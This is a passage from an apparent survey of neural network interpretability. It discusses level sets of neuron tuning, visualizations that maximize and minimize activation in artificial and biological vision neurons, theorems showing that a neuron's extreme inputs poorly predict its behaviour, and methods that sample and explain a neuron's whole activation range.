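With more inputs, the contours have too many dimensions to draw. The level sets of a function of 4,096 numbers are 4,095-dimensional surfaces, so researchers either take a two-dimensional slice or sample points from the surface. Wang and Ponce (2022) did both in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*.

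### Separate peaks in an image network

Wang and Ponce sampled level sets in a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on images altered to fool it. They chose this network because it ranked highly on a benchmark that compares networks with the brain. All their images came from a generator G, a network that turns a vector z of 4,096 numbers into a picture.

For each unit, they first found one peak image I\*. They then looked for images with a chosen activation c by minimising

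|f(G(z)) − c| + β D(G(z), I\*)

where D is a measure of how different two images look. With β = −5 the search prefers images unlike the peak image, and with β = 5 it prefers similar ones. They ran local searches, which started from the peak, and global searches, which started from random values of z. The full experiment covered 60 units in each of six layers, with 11 activation levels, five search conditions and 40 repetitions, or 792,000 runs.

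If a level set is in one piece and a local search can explore all of it, local and global searches should get equally far from the peak image. In every layer, however, the global searches got farther on average. The ratio of global to local distance was 1.53 in one middle block and 1.62 in another, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.30 across units, and it was larger in the high layers. Wang and Ponce concluded that level sets are generally in several pieces and that the peaks are separate, with more isolated peaks in higher layers. They described the peaks of middle-layer units as better connected by "mountain ridges".

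They also measured how far from the peak image local searches could go at a given level of activation, and took the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest. This ratio is 1 for a round peak and large for a long ridge. It was large in the middle layers but averaged only 1.77 in the layer before the output. Near a peak, the activation of units in high layers therefore depends on an image's distance from the peak image, almost regardless of direction, while for units in middle layers the image can change a great deal in some directions with little loss of activation.

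The conclusion about separate peaks assumes that a local search can explore a whole connected level set. But a gradient search for images farther from the peak image can get stuck where every step along the level set leads back towards the peak image, even though a longer route would eventually lead farther away. The local distance would then be too small and the ratio too large. All 40 repetitions start from the same peak, so they may well get stuck in the same places.

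The volcano shows a second way to get a high ratio. At level 5, a search that starts at the peak (1, 0) and slides into the crater stops on the inner loop, at most 1.54 from the peak. A search from elsewhere can reach the far side of the outer loop, 2.31 away. The ratio is 1.5, about the same as in the network's middle layers, although the region above level 5 is one connected ring. In many dimensions, the same effect requires a low region enclosed on every side, which may be rare, but a distance ratio can't rule it out.

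Distances also don't measure how deep the valleys are. Wang and Ponce could have measured activation along paths between the images from their local and global searches, and adjusted the paths to raise it where it dropped. The lowest activation on each adjusted path would be a lower limit on the height of the pass between the two images. Without this test, their results are reasonable evidence that strong inputs are spread more widely than a search from one peak reveals, but weaker evidence that deep valleys separate them. The difference between layers is more convincing than the ratio in any one layer, as long as searches don't get stuck much more often in high layers.

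### Maps from monkey visual cortex

For the two-dimensional slices, Wang and Ponce used 90 maps recorded with electrodes from neurons in three areas of monkey visual cortex: V1, which receives visual signals first, then V4, and then the posterior inferotemporal cortex (pIT). They first measured such maps for *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022), which describes smooth, bell-shaped responses around the peaks.

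In each session, a search algorithm changed the generator's 4,096 numbers to raise the firing rate at one recording site, which could be a single neuron or a small cluster. Wang and Ponce then took the three directions in which the search had moved most and used them to define a hemisphere centred on the optimised image. They showed the monkey a regular grid of images from this hemisphere and recorded the responses. They smoothed the map of responses and drew its contours at 21 levels.

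For each map, they noted the lowest level at which the contour was still a single loop. A low value means the map looks like one bell over most of its height, while a high value means the contour breaks up or runs off the edge not far below the peak. The value fell from V1 through V4 to pIT, and its rank correlation with the area's position in that order was −0.565. Maps of pIT neurons more often showed one sharp peak, and maps of V1 neurons more often showed several peaks on high ground. Noise in the recordings can create false islands, and smoothing can remove real ones. But about 9,500 maps from the artificial network, which has no such noise, showed nearly the same trend with depth, with a correlation of −0.589.

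Higher areas and layers look more single-peaked in the slices, even though the global search finds more isolated peaks there, because a slice centred on a narrow peak shows only that peak and the low ground around it. The slice covers three of the generator's 4,096 dimensions, and a direction chosen at random typically lies about 88 degrees from the slice. The map will therefore almost certainly miss a second peak unless something links that peak to the path of the original search.

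A slice can also make one connected ridge look like separate peaks. A slice through the volcano along the line y = 0 shows two peaks with a deep valley between them, because it leaves out the rim that connects them. Several islands on a map of a V1 neuron or a middle unit may belong to one winding ridge in the same way. So the slices and the global search agree if peaks in higher layers are narrow and far apart, and those in middle layers are long and partly connected. Neither kind of slice gives the number of peaks in the whole space.

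Slices do show what can change around a peak without changing the response. For one pIT neuron, whose best image was a round, reddish-pink object, the images on the contour at 80 percent of the maximum response formed a loop through all the hues, with nearly the same shape throughout. In the same session, the neuron also responded to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast, though less strongly than to the best image. Many other contours were harder to describe. Wang and Ponce suggest that when a neuron is sensitive to several features, more of one can make up for less of another, and that most of the resulting combinations have no name.

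### What another generator finds

All these searches covered only images that one generator can make, so the generator determines which peaks they can find. It can also make peaks look more separate than they are, because a path between them may need images outside the generator's range. But a good path within that range is also a good path in the full image space.

*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) compares two simultaneous image searches guided by the same recording sites, across 154 sessions with two monkeys. One search used DeePSim, the generator from the earlier work, whose pictures look like textures, and the other used BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of objects. In V1, all ten searches with DeePSim raised the firing rate significantly, and none of the ten with BigGAN did. In pIT, the success rates were similar, at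 67 of 106 searches with DeePSim and 65 of 106 with BigGAN.

When both searches succeeded at a pIT site, the two images produced almost identical responses on average, 0.821 and 0.820 of the session's maximum. The images looked very different overall. At one site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird on grass whose neck had a similar curve. This suggests that such neurons respond to small local patterns that can occur in many kinds of picture. Comparisons across sites modestly support this. On a standard measure of similarity, pairs of images from the same site averaged 0.414, compared with 0.397 for pairs from different sites. Wang and Ponce did not test paths between the images, so the two may be connected by a ridge of similarly high responses.

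In artificial networks, DeePSim produced higher activations than BigGAN in every layer tested, though the gap was smallest at the output units, which classify objects. A researcher who searched only BigGAN's realistic pictures would therefore have underestimated the maximum activation.

Wang and Ponce also varied the final BigGAN image along 10 to 20 directions in each of 55 experiments, some of them with two further monkeys. After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, 52 percent of the directions that affected the response gave a bell-shaped curve and 12 percent gave a steady slope. After weaker searches, the figures were 25 and 36 percent. The same check is easy to run on artificial networks. If many curves through an optimised input are slopes, the search probably stopped before it reached a peak, and it is too early to count peaks or look for valleys.

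### Varied images that excite one neuron

Neuroscientists have also searched directly for varied images around a neuron's preferred one. The idea came partly from work on artificial networks. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), like *Feature Visualization*, optimised images for variety as well as activation.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, extended this to neurons in mouse V1. They showed mice 5,100 photographs, recorded the responses of thousands of neurons, and trained a convolutional network, known as a digital twin, to predict them. They used it to find the best image for each neuron, then 20 more images that differed as much as possible in their pixels but whose predicted responses were each at least 85 percent of the best image's. The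 next day they showed these images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75 percent of the response to the best image.

Ding and colleagues then tested whether any image close to the best one would work as well as the 20 varied images. Their control images were closer to the best one, pixel by pixel, than any of the 20. Randomly changed versions of the best image produced only 55 percent of the response to the varied images, and similar natural patches produced 63 percent. The response therefore falls quickly in most directions away from the best image and slowly in a few.

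The varied images also showed that, along the ridge, many neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of the visible area, while the other part could contain any piece of a certain texture. Images built by this rule produced 86 percent of the response to the original varied images, compared with 31 percent when the texture filled the whole area. The best image alone could not have shown which part could vary.

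The search starts from the best image and moves away from it, so it is suited to measuring one ridge and could easily miss a distant peak. Starting from different images gave similar sets, which is some evidence against other peaks with large basins. Natural images would have been a poor substitute because only 0.006 percent of 41 million image patches reached the 85 percent mark in the digital twin, and most neurons had 20 or fewer such patches.

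The method transfers directly to artificial networks, since Ding and colleagues ran their searches on one. It is easier to use there because the activation is exact and the search needs no confirmation in an animal. The mixture of fixed pattern and free texture may not transfer, so a researcher would have to test for it in each unit. A path test between the varied images would show whether they lie on one ridge.

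### What least excites a neuron

Maximally activating inputs don't show which inputs suppress a neuron, and those can have a structure of their own. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, looked for the images that suppress neurons in monkey V1 and V4. They trained digital twins on recordings and kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose responses to new images the models predicted well. They then used the models to rank 1.2 million photographs by each neuron's predicted response, and to optimise images to raise or lower that response.

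Many of the neurons fire steadily even when the animal sees a plain grey screen, so an image can push their activity down as well as up. Karantzas and colleagues concentrated on the 315 V1 neurons and 168 V4 neurons whose responses varied gradually across many images, rather than being near zero for most of them. For these neurons, the least exciting photographs resembled each other about as much as the most exciting ones did. In V1, the most exciting photographs were significantly more alike than random ones for 293 of the 315 neurons, and the least exciting ones were for 281.

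They next tested whether a neuron's most and least exciting images both help to predict its responses to the images in between. For each V4 neuron, they scored about 200,000 images by their similarity to each extreme, then fitted a linear formula relating the two scores to the neuron's predicted activity. In the gradual group, the scores explained 23 percent of the variance on average, compared with 4 percent when random images replaced both extremes. Replacing only the least exciting images with random ones also made the fit worse. For the other V4 neurons, which respond strongly to few images, that replacement made almost no difference.

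Images at the low end of a neuron's response range add information for some neurons, although more than three quarters of the variance remains unexplained even with images from both ends. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which describes monkey neurons in words, uses both sets of images for this reason. The evidence comes mostly from digital twins. In real recordings with a small set of test images, the photograph with the lowest predicted response usually did suppress neurons in the gradual group, but the predictions failed for neurons that are nearly silent most of the time.

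Artificial neurons with a ReLU have the same problem as those silent neurons. Their lowest activation is zero, and a huge number of unrelated inputs may produce it, so the choice of "the least activating input" is arbitrary. Minimising the sum before the ReLU avoids the tie and shows what counteracts the neuron's preferred input, although the ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, so differences between them don't affect later layers. Many neurons in language models do pass on negative values, and their minimum directly affects later layers.

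For a linear neuron searched over inputs of a fixed norm, the least activating input is the negative of the most activating one, so it adds no new information. Karantzas and colleagues saw nearly this in simulated simple cells, a textbook model of V1 neurons, whose least exciting images had the same stripes in a shifted position. The real neurons often differed, with no obvious relation between the images that excited them and those that suppressed them. In an artificial network, finding the least activating input takes only one more optimisation, and if it is not the negative of the most activating input, the neuron is likewise not linear over that domain.

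## What can be inferred from a known maximum

Suppose a solver has proved which input activates a neuron most and which activates it least. Erhan and colleagues found what looked like a single peak in most of their units, and inferred that showing this peak characterises a unit well. Geirhos and colleagues examined this kind of inference mathematically, asking how accurately someone who has only the two extreme inputs and their activations can predict the neuron's activation on every other input.

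### Predicting a neuron from its extremes

In their set-up, an input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, such as pixel values, and the activation also lies between 0 and 1. The observer receives four items:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

These four items give more information than most published visualizations, because both extremes are exact. A decoder is any rule that uses them to predict the activation for every input. It may be a formula, another network or a person looking at two pictures. Geirhos and colleagues score a decoder by its largest error on any input.

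Their Proposition 1 concerns a decoder that ignores both pictures and predicts (f_min + f_max)/2 everywhere. The true activation always lies between f_min and f_max, so this prediction is off by at most half the range. For the three-tent neuron, whose activations run from 0 to 10, the decoder predicts 5 and is off by at most 5.

According to Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee an error below half the range, even if the observer knows that f is a neural network, is piecewise affine (made of flat pieces) or is monotonic (raising an input never lowers the activation, or never raises it). For every decoder and every such f, another function f′ of the same class has the same four items, and the decoder's error on f′ is at least that large. Theorem 2 covers the easier task of saying whether each activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Unless f is constant, every decoder is wrong on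 at least one input for some f′ with the same four items.

An observer cannot determine from the four items whether the neuron is f or f′. The theorems still allow a decoder to be right about f, because for any particular neuron, some decoder happens to predict it perfectly.

### Two neurons with the same extremes

One input is enough to see why. Let the neuron's minimum be 0, at x = 0, and its maximum 1, at x = 1. Two functions that fit are

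f₁(x) = 2 ReLU(x − ½)

f₂(x) = 2x − 2 ReLU(x − ½)

The function f₁ stays at 0 until x = ½ and then rises to 1, while f₂ rises to 1 by x = ½ and stays there. A decoder receives the same four items for both functions, so it predicts the same activation p at x = ½. The true activations are f₁(½) = 0 and f₂(½) = 1. The two errors, |p| and |1 − p|, add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least ½.

Both functions are monotonic, piecewise affine and easy to build as networks, so this pair proves the theorem for all three classes. Geirhos and colleagues also cover networks that fit some dataset as well as possible. For f₁, they take inputs spread evenly over the domain and label each one 1 with probability f₁(x), which makes f₁ the best possible predictor of the labels. So there is a dataset that f₁ fits best, though it may look nothing like real training data.

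Because these functions have flat parts, some of their extremes are tied. Every input up to ½ minimizes f₁, for example, so the two functions share their extremes only if the observer is given the right one of the tied inputs. A slight tilt removes the ties. The functions 0.02x + 1.96 ReLU(x − ½) and 1.98x − 1.96 ReLU(x − ½) each reach their minimum only at x = 0 and their maximum only at x = 1. At x = ½ they equal 0.01 and 0.99, so any decoder errs by at least 0.49 there on one of them.

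The proof of Theorem 2 shows only that the decoder misjudges at least one input, although the theorem as printed uses a measure that averages over inputs. A steeper pair of neurons gives a stronger result. If one neuron stays near 0 until x = 0.99 and the other is near 1 from x = 0.01 onwards, they differ by almost 1 on 98 percent of the inputs. Any decoder then has an average error of nearly ½ on at least one of the two neurons, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. The decoder may still do well on the other neuron, but its failure is not limited to a few unlucky inputs.

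The same thing can happen with images. Suppose one neuron outputs the value of the darkest pixel and another outputs the value of the brightest. Both give their minimum on an all-black image and their maximum on an all-white one, so an observer would probably call both brightness detectors. Yet on any photograph with both a black and a white pixel, the darkest-pixel neuron outputs 0 and the brightest-pixel neuron outputs 1. ReLU networks can compute both functions, since the larger of a and b is a + ReLU(b − a).

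### What further knowledge about the neuron adds

Geirhos and colleagues work through increasingly strong assumptions about the neuron:

| What the observer knows about f | Best guaranteed error | Can the observer tell which extreme f(x) is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half the range | No |
| It is a neural network, possibly the best fit to some data | Half the range | No |
| It is piecewise affine, or monotonic | Half the range | No |
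| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | Half the range, unless L is small | Only if L is small |
| It is convex | At least a quarter of the range | No |
| It is affine (linear plus a constant), with several inputs | Half the range in some cases | Not in general |
| It is affine with one input, or constant | Zero | Yes |

Knowing that a function is convex reduces the average error of a prediction but hardly improves the guarantee at the worst input. A convex function never rises above the straight line between its values at two inputs, but it can fall far below it. Geirhos and colleagues obtain the figure of a quarter by comparing a straight line with a function that stays flat until the midpoint. A function that stays at 0 until x = 0.98 and then rises to 1 is also convex, and it differs from the straight line by 0.98 at that point. With one input and the extremes at 0 and 1, predicting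 x/2 errs by at most a quarter on average.

The result for affine functions may be surprising, since the maximum of a linear neuron over inputs of fixed norm reveals the weights themselves. On a cube, the maximising input is 1 wherever the weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative, so it reveals only the signs. For example, 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂ and 0.01x₁ + 0.99x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) they equal 0.99 and 0.01. The paper's appendix wrongly includes this pair of corners among the cases where the extremes determine the function, although it correctly proves that they do not for the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0).

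Geirhos and colleagues point out that removing the limits on individual inputs, or adding a regulariser, could make an affine neuron predictable again. For a linear image neuron, limiting the overall norm therefore gives a more informative picture than limiting each pixel, because a per-pixel limit produces an image of fully dark and fully bright pixels regardless of how large the weights are.

Knowing more peaks does not solve the general problem. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions could share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently near those peaks.

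### How far a limit on the slope reaches

A limit on the slope is the most natural way to make a peak informative about its surroundings. A function is L-Lipschitz if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

for all inputs x and y. The distance on the right is the largest change in any single coordinate. Take L = 10 and activations from 0 to 1. An input at distance δ from the maximum must then have an activation of at least 1 − 10δ. That is 0.8 at a distance of 0.02 and 0.5 at 0.05. From 0.1 onwards the maximum guarantees nothing.

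If a high activation means one in the upper half of the range, the guarantee therefore holds up to 0.05 away from the maximising input in every direction. For an image, this means the guarantee holds only if no pixel changes by more than about 12 of 255 grey levels. The region is a cube with sides of at most 0.1, so it fills at most 0.1^d of the input domain. This limit is a thousandth for three inputs and 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ for the 784 pixels of a small grey-scale image. If the maximising image consists only of fully black and fully white pixels, the region is even smaller, because half of each side lies outside the domain.

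Inputs near the minimum are similarly guaranteed to have low activation. An input at least 0.1 from both the maximum and the minimum could have any activation from 0 to 1 without exceeding the slope limit. With ten input variables, at most about one input in five million lies within 0.1 of either point.

For this slope and range, Theorem 4 in the appendix gives the usual bound of half the range when the extremes are at least 0.2 apart. It also gives a bound for closer extremes, but that bound can't be right as printed. For extremes at 0.5 and 0.65 on a line, it implies that every decoder has an error of at least 5, but guessing the midpoint of the range is never off by more than ½. The correct bound here is also ½, because the input 0 is more than 0.1 away from both extremes.

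With one input, L = 1 is the smallest slope limit that allows the activation to go from 0 to 1, and a straight line is then the only possibility. This exception for small L in the table disappears with more inputs. The darkest-pixel and brightest-pixel neurons both satisfy L = 1, since neither output can change by more than the largest change in any pixel. An observer therefore can't tell which of the two neurons produced the black and white pictures, even with the tightest possible slope limit.

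### A single peak unlike any typical input

A maximum can also mislead when a neuron has only one peak. Huszár (2017), in *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*, imagines a neuron that responds perfectly to images of Gaussian noise. These images look like television static because each pixel takes an independent random value from a bell curve. Yet the image that activates the neuron most may be a plain grey square.

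To see how, measure each pixel's difference from mid-grey in standard deviations of the noise, and let the neuron's activation be the logarithm of the noise's probability density, leaving out a constant:

f(x) = −‖x‖² / 2

This function is concave, and its only peak is x = 0, the grey square. Gradient ascent with suitably small steps reaches it from any starting point. But noise images lie far from this peak. With 100 × 100 pixels, ‖x‖² is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1, so the norm is close to 100. *The Typical Set of a High-Dimensional Gaussian Distribution* gives the standard deviation of the norm as about 0.71 in high dimensions. Nearly every noise image therefore lies between 98 and 102 units from the grey square, and the chance that one lies closer than 90 units is less than one in 10⁴⁴.

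The density is highest at the grey square, but there is almost no volume around it. At distance r from the square, the density is proportional to e^(−r²/2), while the volume of a thin shell grows as r⁹⁹⁹⁹. Their product is greatest at r = √9999, which is almost exactly 100.

The grey square has an activation of 0, and noise images have activations of about −5,000, give or take 71. A photograph whose pixels typically differ from grey three times as much as the noise pixels do has an activation of about −45,000. The neuron would therefore perfectly separate noise from such photographs in a dataset containing both. The top example among a million noise images would have a norm of about 97 and look like ordinary static. In this case, ranking the dataset leads to a better description than the proven global maximum does.

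The grey square still correctly shows that the activation rises as the contrast falls, but it would be a mistake to infer that the images that usually activate the neuron look grey.

Huszár adds that the most probable image may be the same grey square when neighbouring pixels vary together. Noise of that kind can look like clouds or stripes. The matching neuron is

f(x) = −½ xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x

where Σ records how the pixels vary together. Its peak is at x = 0 for every Σ, so detectors of static, clouds and stripes all have the same maximum. Requiring the image to be 100 units from grey would not help either. All images at that distance activate the static neuron equally, including a plain image in which every pixel is one standard deviation lighter than mid-grey.

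For some noise detectors, ordinary noise images do lie close to the maximum, for example if the activation is −(‖x‖ − 100)². Huszár claims only that the optimum may be a grey square, but that possibility is enough to show that a neuron's only peak may not be representative of the images it detects.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, use the example in a broader criticism of visualizations. They argue that an appealing picture encourages people to assume it represents the neuron's behaviour, and that researchers do not always test this assumption. They consider it a weak hypothesis that an optimal input exists or has certain qualities. They recommend comparing individual examples with other samples, for instance by checking where each example falls in the distribution of the quantity of interest. For the noise neuron, the grey square's activation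 is about 71 standard deviations above the average for noise images.

In *Diverse feature visualizations*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) describe the image that activates a unit most strongly as a very incomplete picture of what the unit computes, because it can't show which changes in the input the unit ignores.

### Whether trained neurons are worst cases

One objection to the theorems is that training may never produce the function f′ that defeats the decoder. The proof also applies to any finite list of inputs and activations, not only to maxima, because some function agrees with the list and behaves differently elsewhere. Yet few people would say that testing a classifier on 10,000 photographs reveals nothing about it.

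Random test inputs, however, have an advantage over extremes. If a neuron's activation exceeds some threshold on 300 of 1,000 randomly drawn inputs, the true share is very probably between 27 and 33 percent, whatever function the neuron computes. Extremes provide no such guarantee because they are not random draws, so anyone who generalises from them has to rely on how trained neurons usually behave.

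Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is a worst-case one. They respond that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could learn, and that each can be extended to a large family. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that the proof needs bizarre functions, but it doesn't establish how often training produces such counterexamples. They leave that as an open problem, because solving it seems to require knowing which functions training tends to find on realistic data. They also compare their result to a "no free lunch" theorem, in which success on some functions entails failure on others. Human observers who do better than chance therefore don't contradict the theory, and they may rarely encounter the functions they would fail on if training seldom produces them.

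Some trained networks have maxima unlike their typical outputs. The clearest evidence comes from the probabilities that language models assign to whole texts. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences under a trained model. Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so their search could discard any partial translation that was less probable than the best complete one found so far. For 51.8 percent of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. The usual approximate search never returned an empty translation, and its translations scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 2.1 for the exact maxima. Under a stronger model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8 percent of the sentences.

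Yoshida and Goyal (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that a tiny amount of repetitive noise in the data is enough to cause this. If one training translation in 100,000 is blank and the rest are spread evenly over a million good wordings, the blank is about ten times as probable as any single good translation. Yoshida and Goyal also found degenerate maxima in variants of the language model LLaMA-7B, although restricting the search to outputs of a given length led to more fluent ones. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that many of these maxima are not degenerate, and that when an instruction-tuned model's maximum isn't empty, it is usually of high quality.

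Image generators show a similar effect. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) steered diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, towards images of high probability density. The results were often blurry or looked like cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised the density a model gave them, and stronger blurring raised it more.

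These findings are evidence against the idea that training on natural data removes such maxima, but they are weak evidence of how common the problem is among neurons. Probability has to be shared among all possible outputs, so each of many good translations receives only a small part, but a neuron doesn't have to divide its activation this way.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised inputs for a model that predicts brain responses, so the results could be checked against existing neuroscience. For a brain region known to respond to faces, the optimised inputs looked like faces across runs. However, the run with the highest activation did not give the clearest face, and the paper recommends choosing a representative result by inspection, which is harder when nobody knows in advance what the unit responds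 to. The paper also warns that the optimised patterns exceed anything in the natural distribution, so they may reflect quirks of the model.

A network can behave normally on natural inputs even when its neurons' maximally activating inputs reveal little about what those neurons compute. Geirhos and colleagues altered the visualizations of a whole output layer while the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

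### What average-case evidence would look like

An average-case test would pick neurons at random from trained networks and draw inputs from the data that those networks receive. A decoder, fixed in advance, would predict the activations from each neuron's extremes. One could then calculate

gain = 1 − E_own / E_swapped

where E_own is the decoder's average error when it receives the neuron's own extreme inputs, and E_swapped is its average error when it receives another neuron's. In both cases it would receive the correct minimum and maximum activations. A gain of 0 would mean that the pictures contribute nothing specific to the neuron, and a gain of 1 that the predictions are perfect.

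The comparison is necessary because a decoder can do well on average without using the pictures. For the three-tent neuron, predicting 0 everywhere gives an average error of 1.45 over the whole domain and a largest error of 10, while the midpoint guess gives about 3.7 and 5. Many neurons are inactive on most inputs, so a decoder that predicts low activations could have a low average error even if the pictures were useless.

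The test should report the spread across neurons as well as the average, because a good average could hide a group of neurons whose extremes are misleading. It should also include networks that were not used to design the decoder. Even then, users would need a way to recognise the misleading cases in advance. Geirhos and colleagues know of no such method, but suggest that information about the data or the training procedure might help.

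Karantzas and colleagues came close to such a test in monkey neurons. They compared predictions based on a neuron's most and least exciting images with predictions based on random ones. But they fitted their formula to each neuron's activity on other images, so it had more information than a decoder given only the extremes.

Geirhos and colleagues think visualizations could become more reliable if researchers moved away from activation maximization or built networks whose structure makes stronger assumptions valid. A newer method, *VITAL* (2025), is meant to make visualizations more understandable by aligning them with a distribution. The theorems would still apply to better-looking pictures, but one could measure whether such pictures increase the gain. In their conference poster, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore and form hypotheses, not to confirm them. For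 example, someone who saw the grey square and hypothesised that Huszár's neuron responds only to plain images could find the mistake by comparing the neuron's activations on static and on photographs.

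## Describing the whole activation range

The two extremes of a neuron's activation range don't determine the rest of it. In one much-studied image classifier, the rest matters because neurons affect the output across a far wider range of inputs than the top ones. A description of the top inputs would cover most of what a neuron does if it changed the network's output mainly on those inputs.

### What the network loses without a neuron

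Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set the channels of a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and ran the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet through each altered network. For image i, let cᵢ be 1 if the intact network names the right class and 0 if it doesn't, and let Lᵢ be its loss. Let c′ᵢ and L′ᵢ be the same quantities without the channel. The channel's impact on the image is

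Iᵢ = ½ [ (cᵢ − c′ᵢ) / Σc − (Lᵢ − L′ᵢ) / ΣL ]

where Σc and ΣL are the intact network's totals over all images. A positive impact means that the channel helped. Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the images by the channel's mean activation and asked how much of the total impact, ignoring signs, came from the top fraction β:

T(β) = (sum of |Iᵢ| over the top fraction β) / (sum of |Iᵢ| over all images)

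If every image mattered equally, T(β) would equal β. The table shows the averages over channels.

| Images, ranked by activation | First convolution | Last block | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

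The top 15 images thus account for about 0.25% of a channel's total effect. MILAN, which trains a network to describe neurons in words, uses the top 15 images for each neuron.

Each of the top 15 images has, on average, 8.6 times the effect of an average image. This advantage is greater in the last block than in the first convolution, where the effect is almost even across images. But there are so few top images that the rest of the dataset has a larger combined effect.

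These figures may overstate how widely a channel is useful, because adding up absolute values also counts noise. Suppose a channel improves the result by 10 units on each of 500 images and randomly shifts it up or down by 0.2 units on each of the other 49,500. The random shifts nearly cancel, so the 500 images account for almost all of the net benefit. In absolute terms, however, the shifts add up to 9,900 units and the improvements to 5,000, so the 500 images would account for only 34 percent of the impact.

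The accuracy term also adds noise, because almost any small disturbance can switch a borderline image between correctly and incorrectly classified, whatever the channel represents. If the network classifies three quarters of the images correctly, one image that changes from right to wrong counts as much as a rise in loss of 1.33 times the average.

Setting a channel to zero is also a crude way to remove it. A channel that output 2 on every image would carry no information, but later layers would have been trained with the 2 present, so removing it could change the network's output on every image. Replacing the activation with its average would avoid this problem. Even so, a channel that matters only on its top 15 images would produce the measured figures only if the measurement were very noisy.

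Images that activate a neuron weakly can also have a different subject from those that activate it most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng divided the range of neuron 136, a channel in the last block, into eight equal steps from zero to its maximum and counted the classes of the images at each step. Snow and skiing were most common in the upper steps, while dog-like animals were most common in the lower ones. The older methods in their comparison described only the upper part of the range. Neuron 140 responded to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different levels.

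### Sampling every level

The simplest remedy is to group the activations recorded in a dataset search by strength and look at examples from each group. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) did something similar with optimised images in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. They found that evenly spaced points between the lowest and highest observed values gave the most informative images. They used their method to describe directions shared by groups of neurons, and tried it only on the first two layers of GoogLeNet.

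The choice of groups matters because most activations are weak. Suppose 99 percent of them are below a tenth of the maximum. If the researcher divides the inputs into ten groups of equal size, the lower nine groups will contain only weak activations, and the top group will still be 90 percent weak activations. If the groups instead cover equal ranges of activation, the upper ones may contain only a few inputs, perhaps all from one document.

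Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use a compromise. They divide a feature's activations into 20 bins and give each activation in a bin of size n the weight

1 / n^0.9

so that the bin as a whole has weight n^0.1. A bin with a million activations is then only 2.5 times as likely to supply an example as a bin with a hundred. They draw 100 examples this way. EleutherAI, a research group, similarly takes examples from every tenth of a feature's activations when it tests descriptions, and adds inputs that don't activate the feature.

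Storing all the activations takes a lot of memory, although less for sparse features, which are zero on most inputs. Examples from across the range are also harder to describe than a list of near-identical top examples. Oikarinen and Weng mention an earlier method that writes a separate logical formula for each of five activation levels, for a total of 15 concepts per neuron. No sampling method can show kinds of input that the corpus lacks.

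Wider sampling doesn't make up for a small corpus either. Golimblevskaia and colleagues sampled the whole range on 24 million tokens and got descriptions competitive with older ones based on larger corpora. But their best descriptions came from the top examples in 2.3 billion tokens. Because the corpus and the sampling rule changed together, this comparison can't separate their effects.

### A weighted sum of concepts

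A reader who has examples from every level still has to turn them into a description. Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations do this with a formula such as

f(x) ≈ w₁ P(skiing | x) + w₂ P(dog | x)

where P(dog | x) is the probability that image x contains a dog. If w₁ is three times w₂, the formula predicts strong activation for skiing and weaker activation for dogs, which is roughly how neuron 136 behaves. The method finds the concepts and weights as follows:

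1. Take a list of concepts and estimate how likely each one is to appear in each image. The estimates come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that compares images with text, adjusted so that its scores match human labels.
2. Fit a weight for every concept so that the weighted sum predicts the neuron's activation on 70 percent of the images. A penalty pushes most weights to zero.
3. Build a short list from the concepts with the largest weights. At each step, try ten of them, add the one that most improves the prediction, and fit the weights again. Stop at ten concepts, or when the correlation on separate images improves by less than 0.02.

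Because the fit uses images from the whole range, weak activations affect the result as well as strong ones. For ResNet-50, predictions from SigLIP-based explanations had an average correlation of 0.377 with the true activations on new images, compared with 0.187 for the best older method. Some of this gain may come from length, because the new explanations averaged 4.7 concepts and the old ones were a single phrase. But in a vision transformer, the new explanations averaged only 1.8 concepts and still raised the correlation from 0.172 to 0.349.

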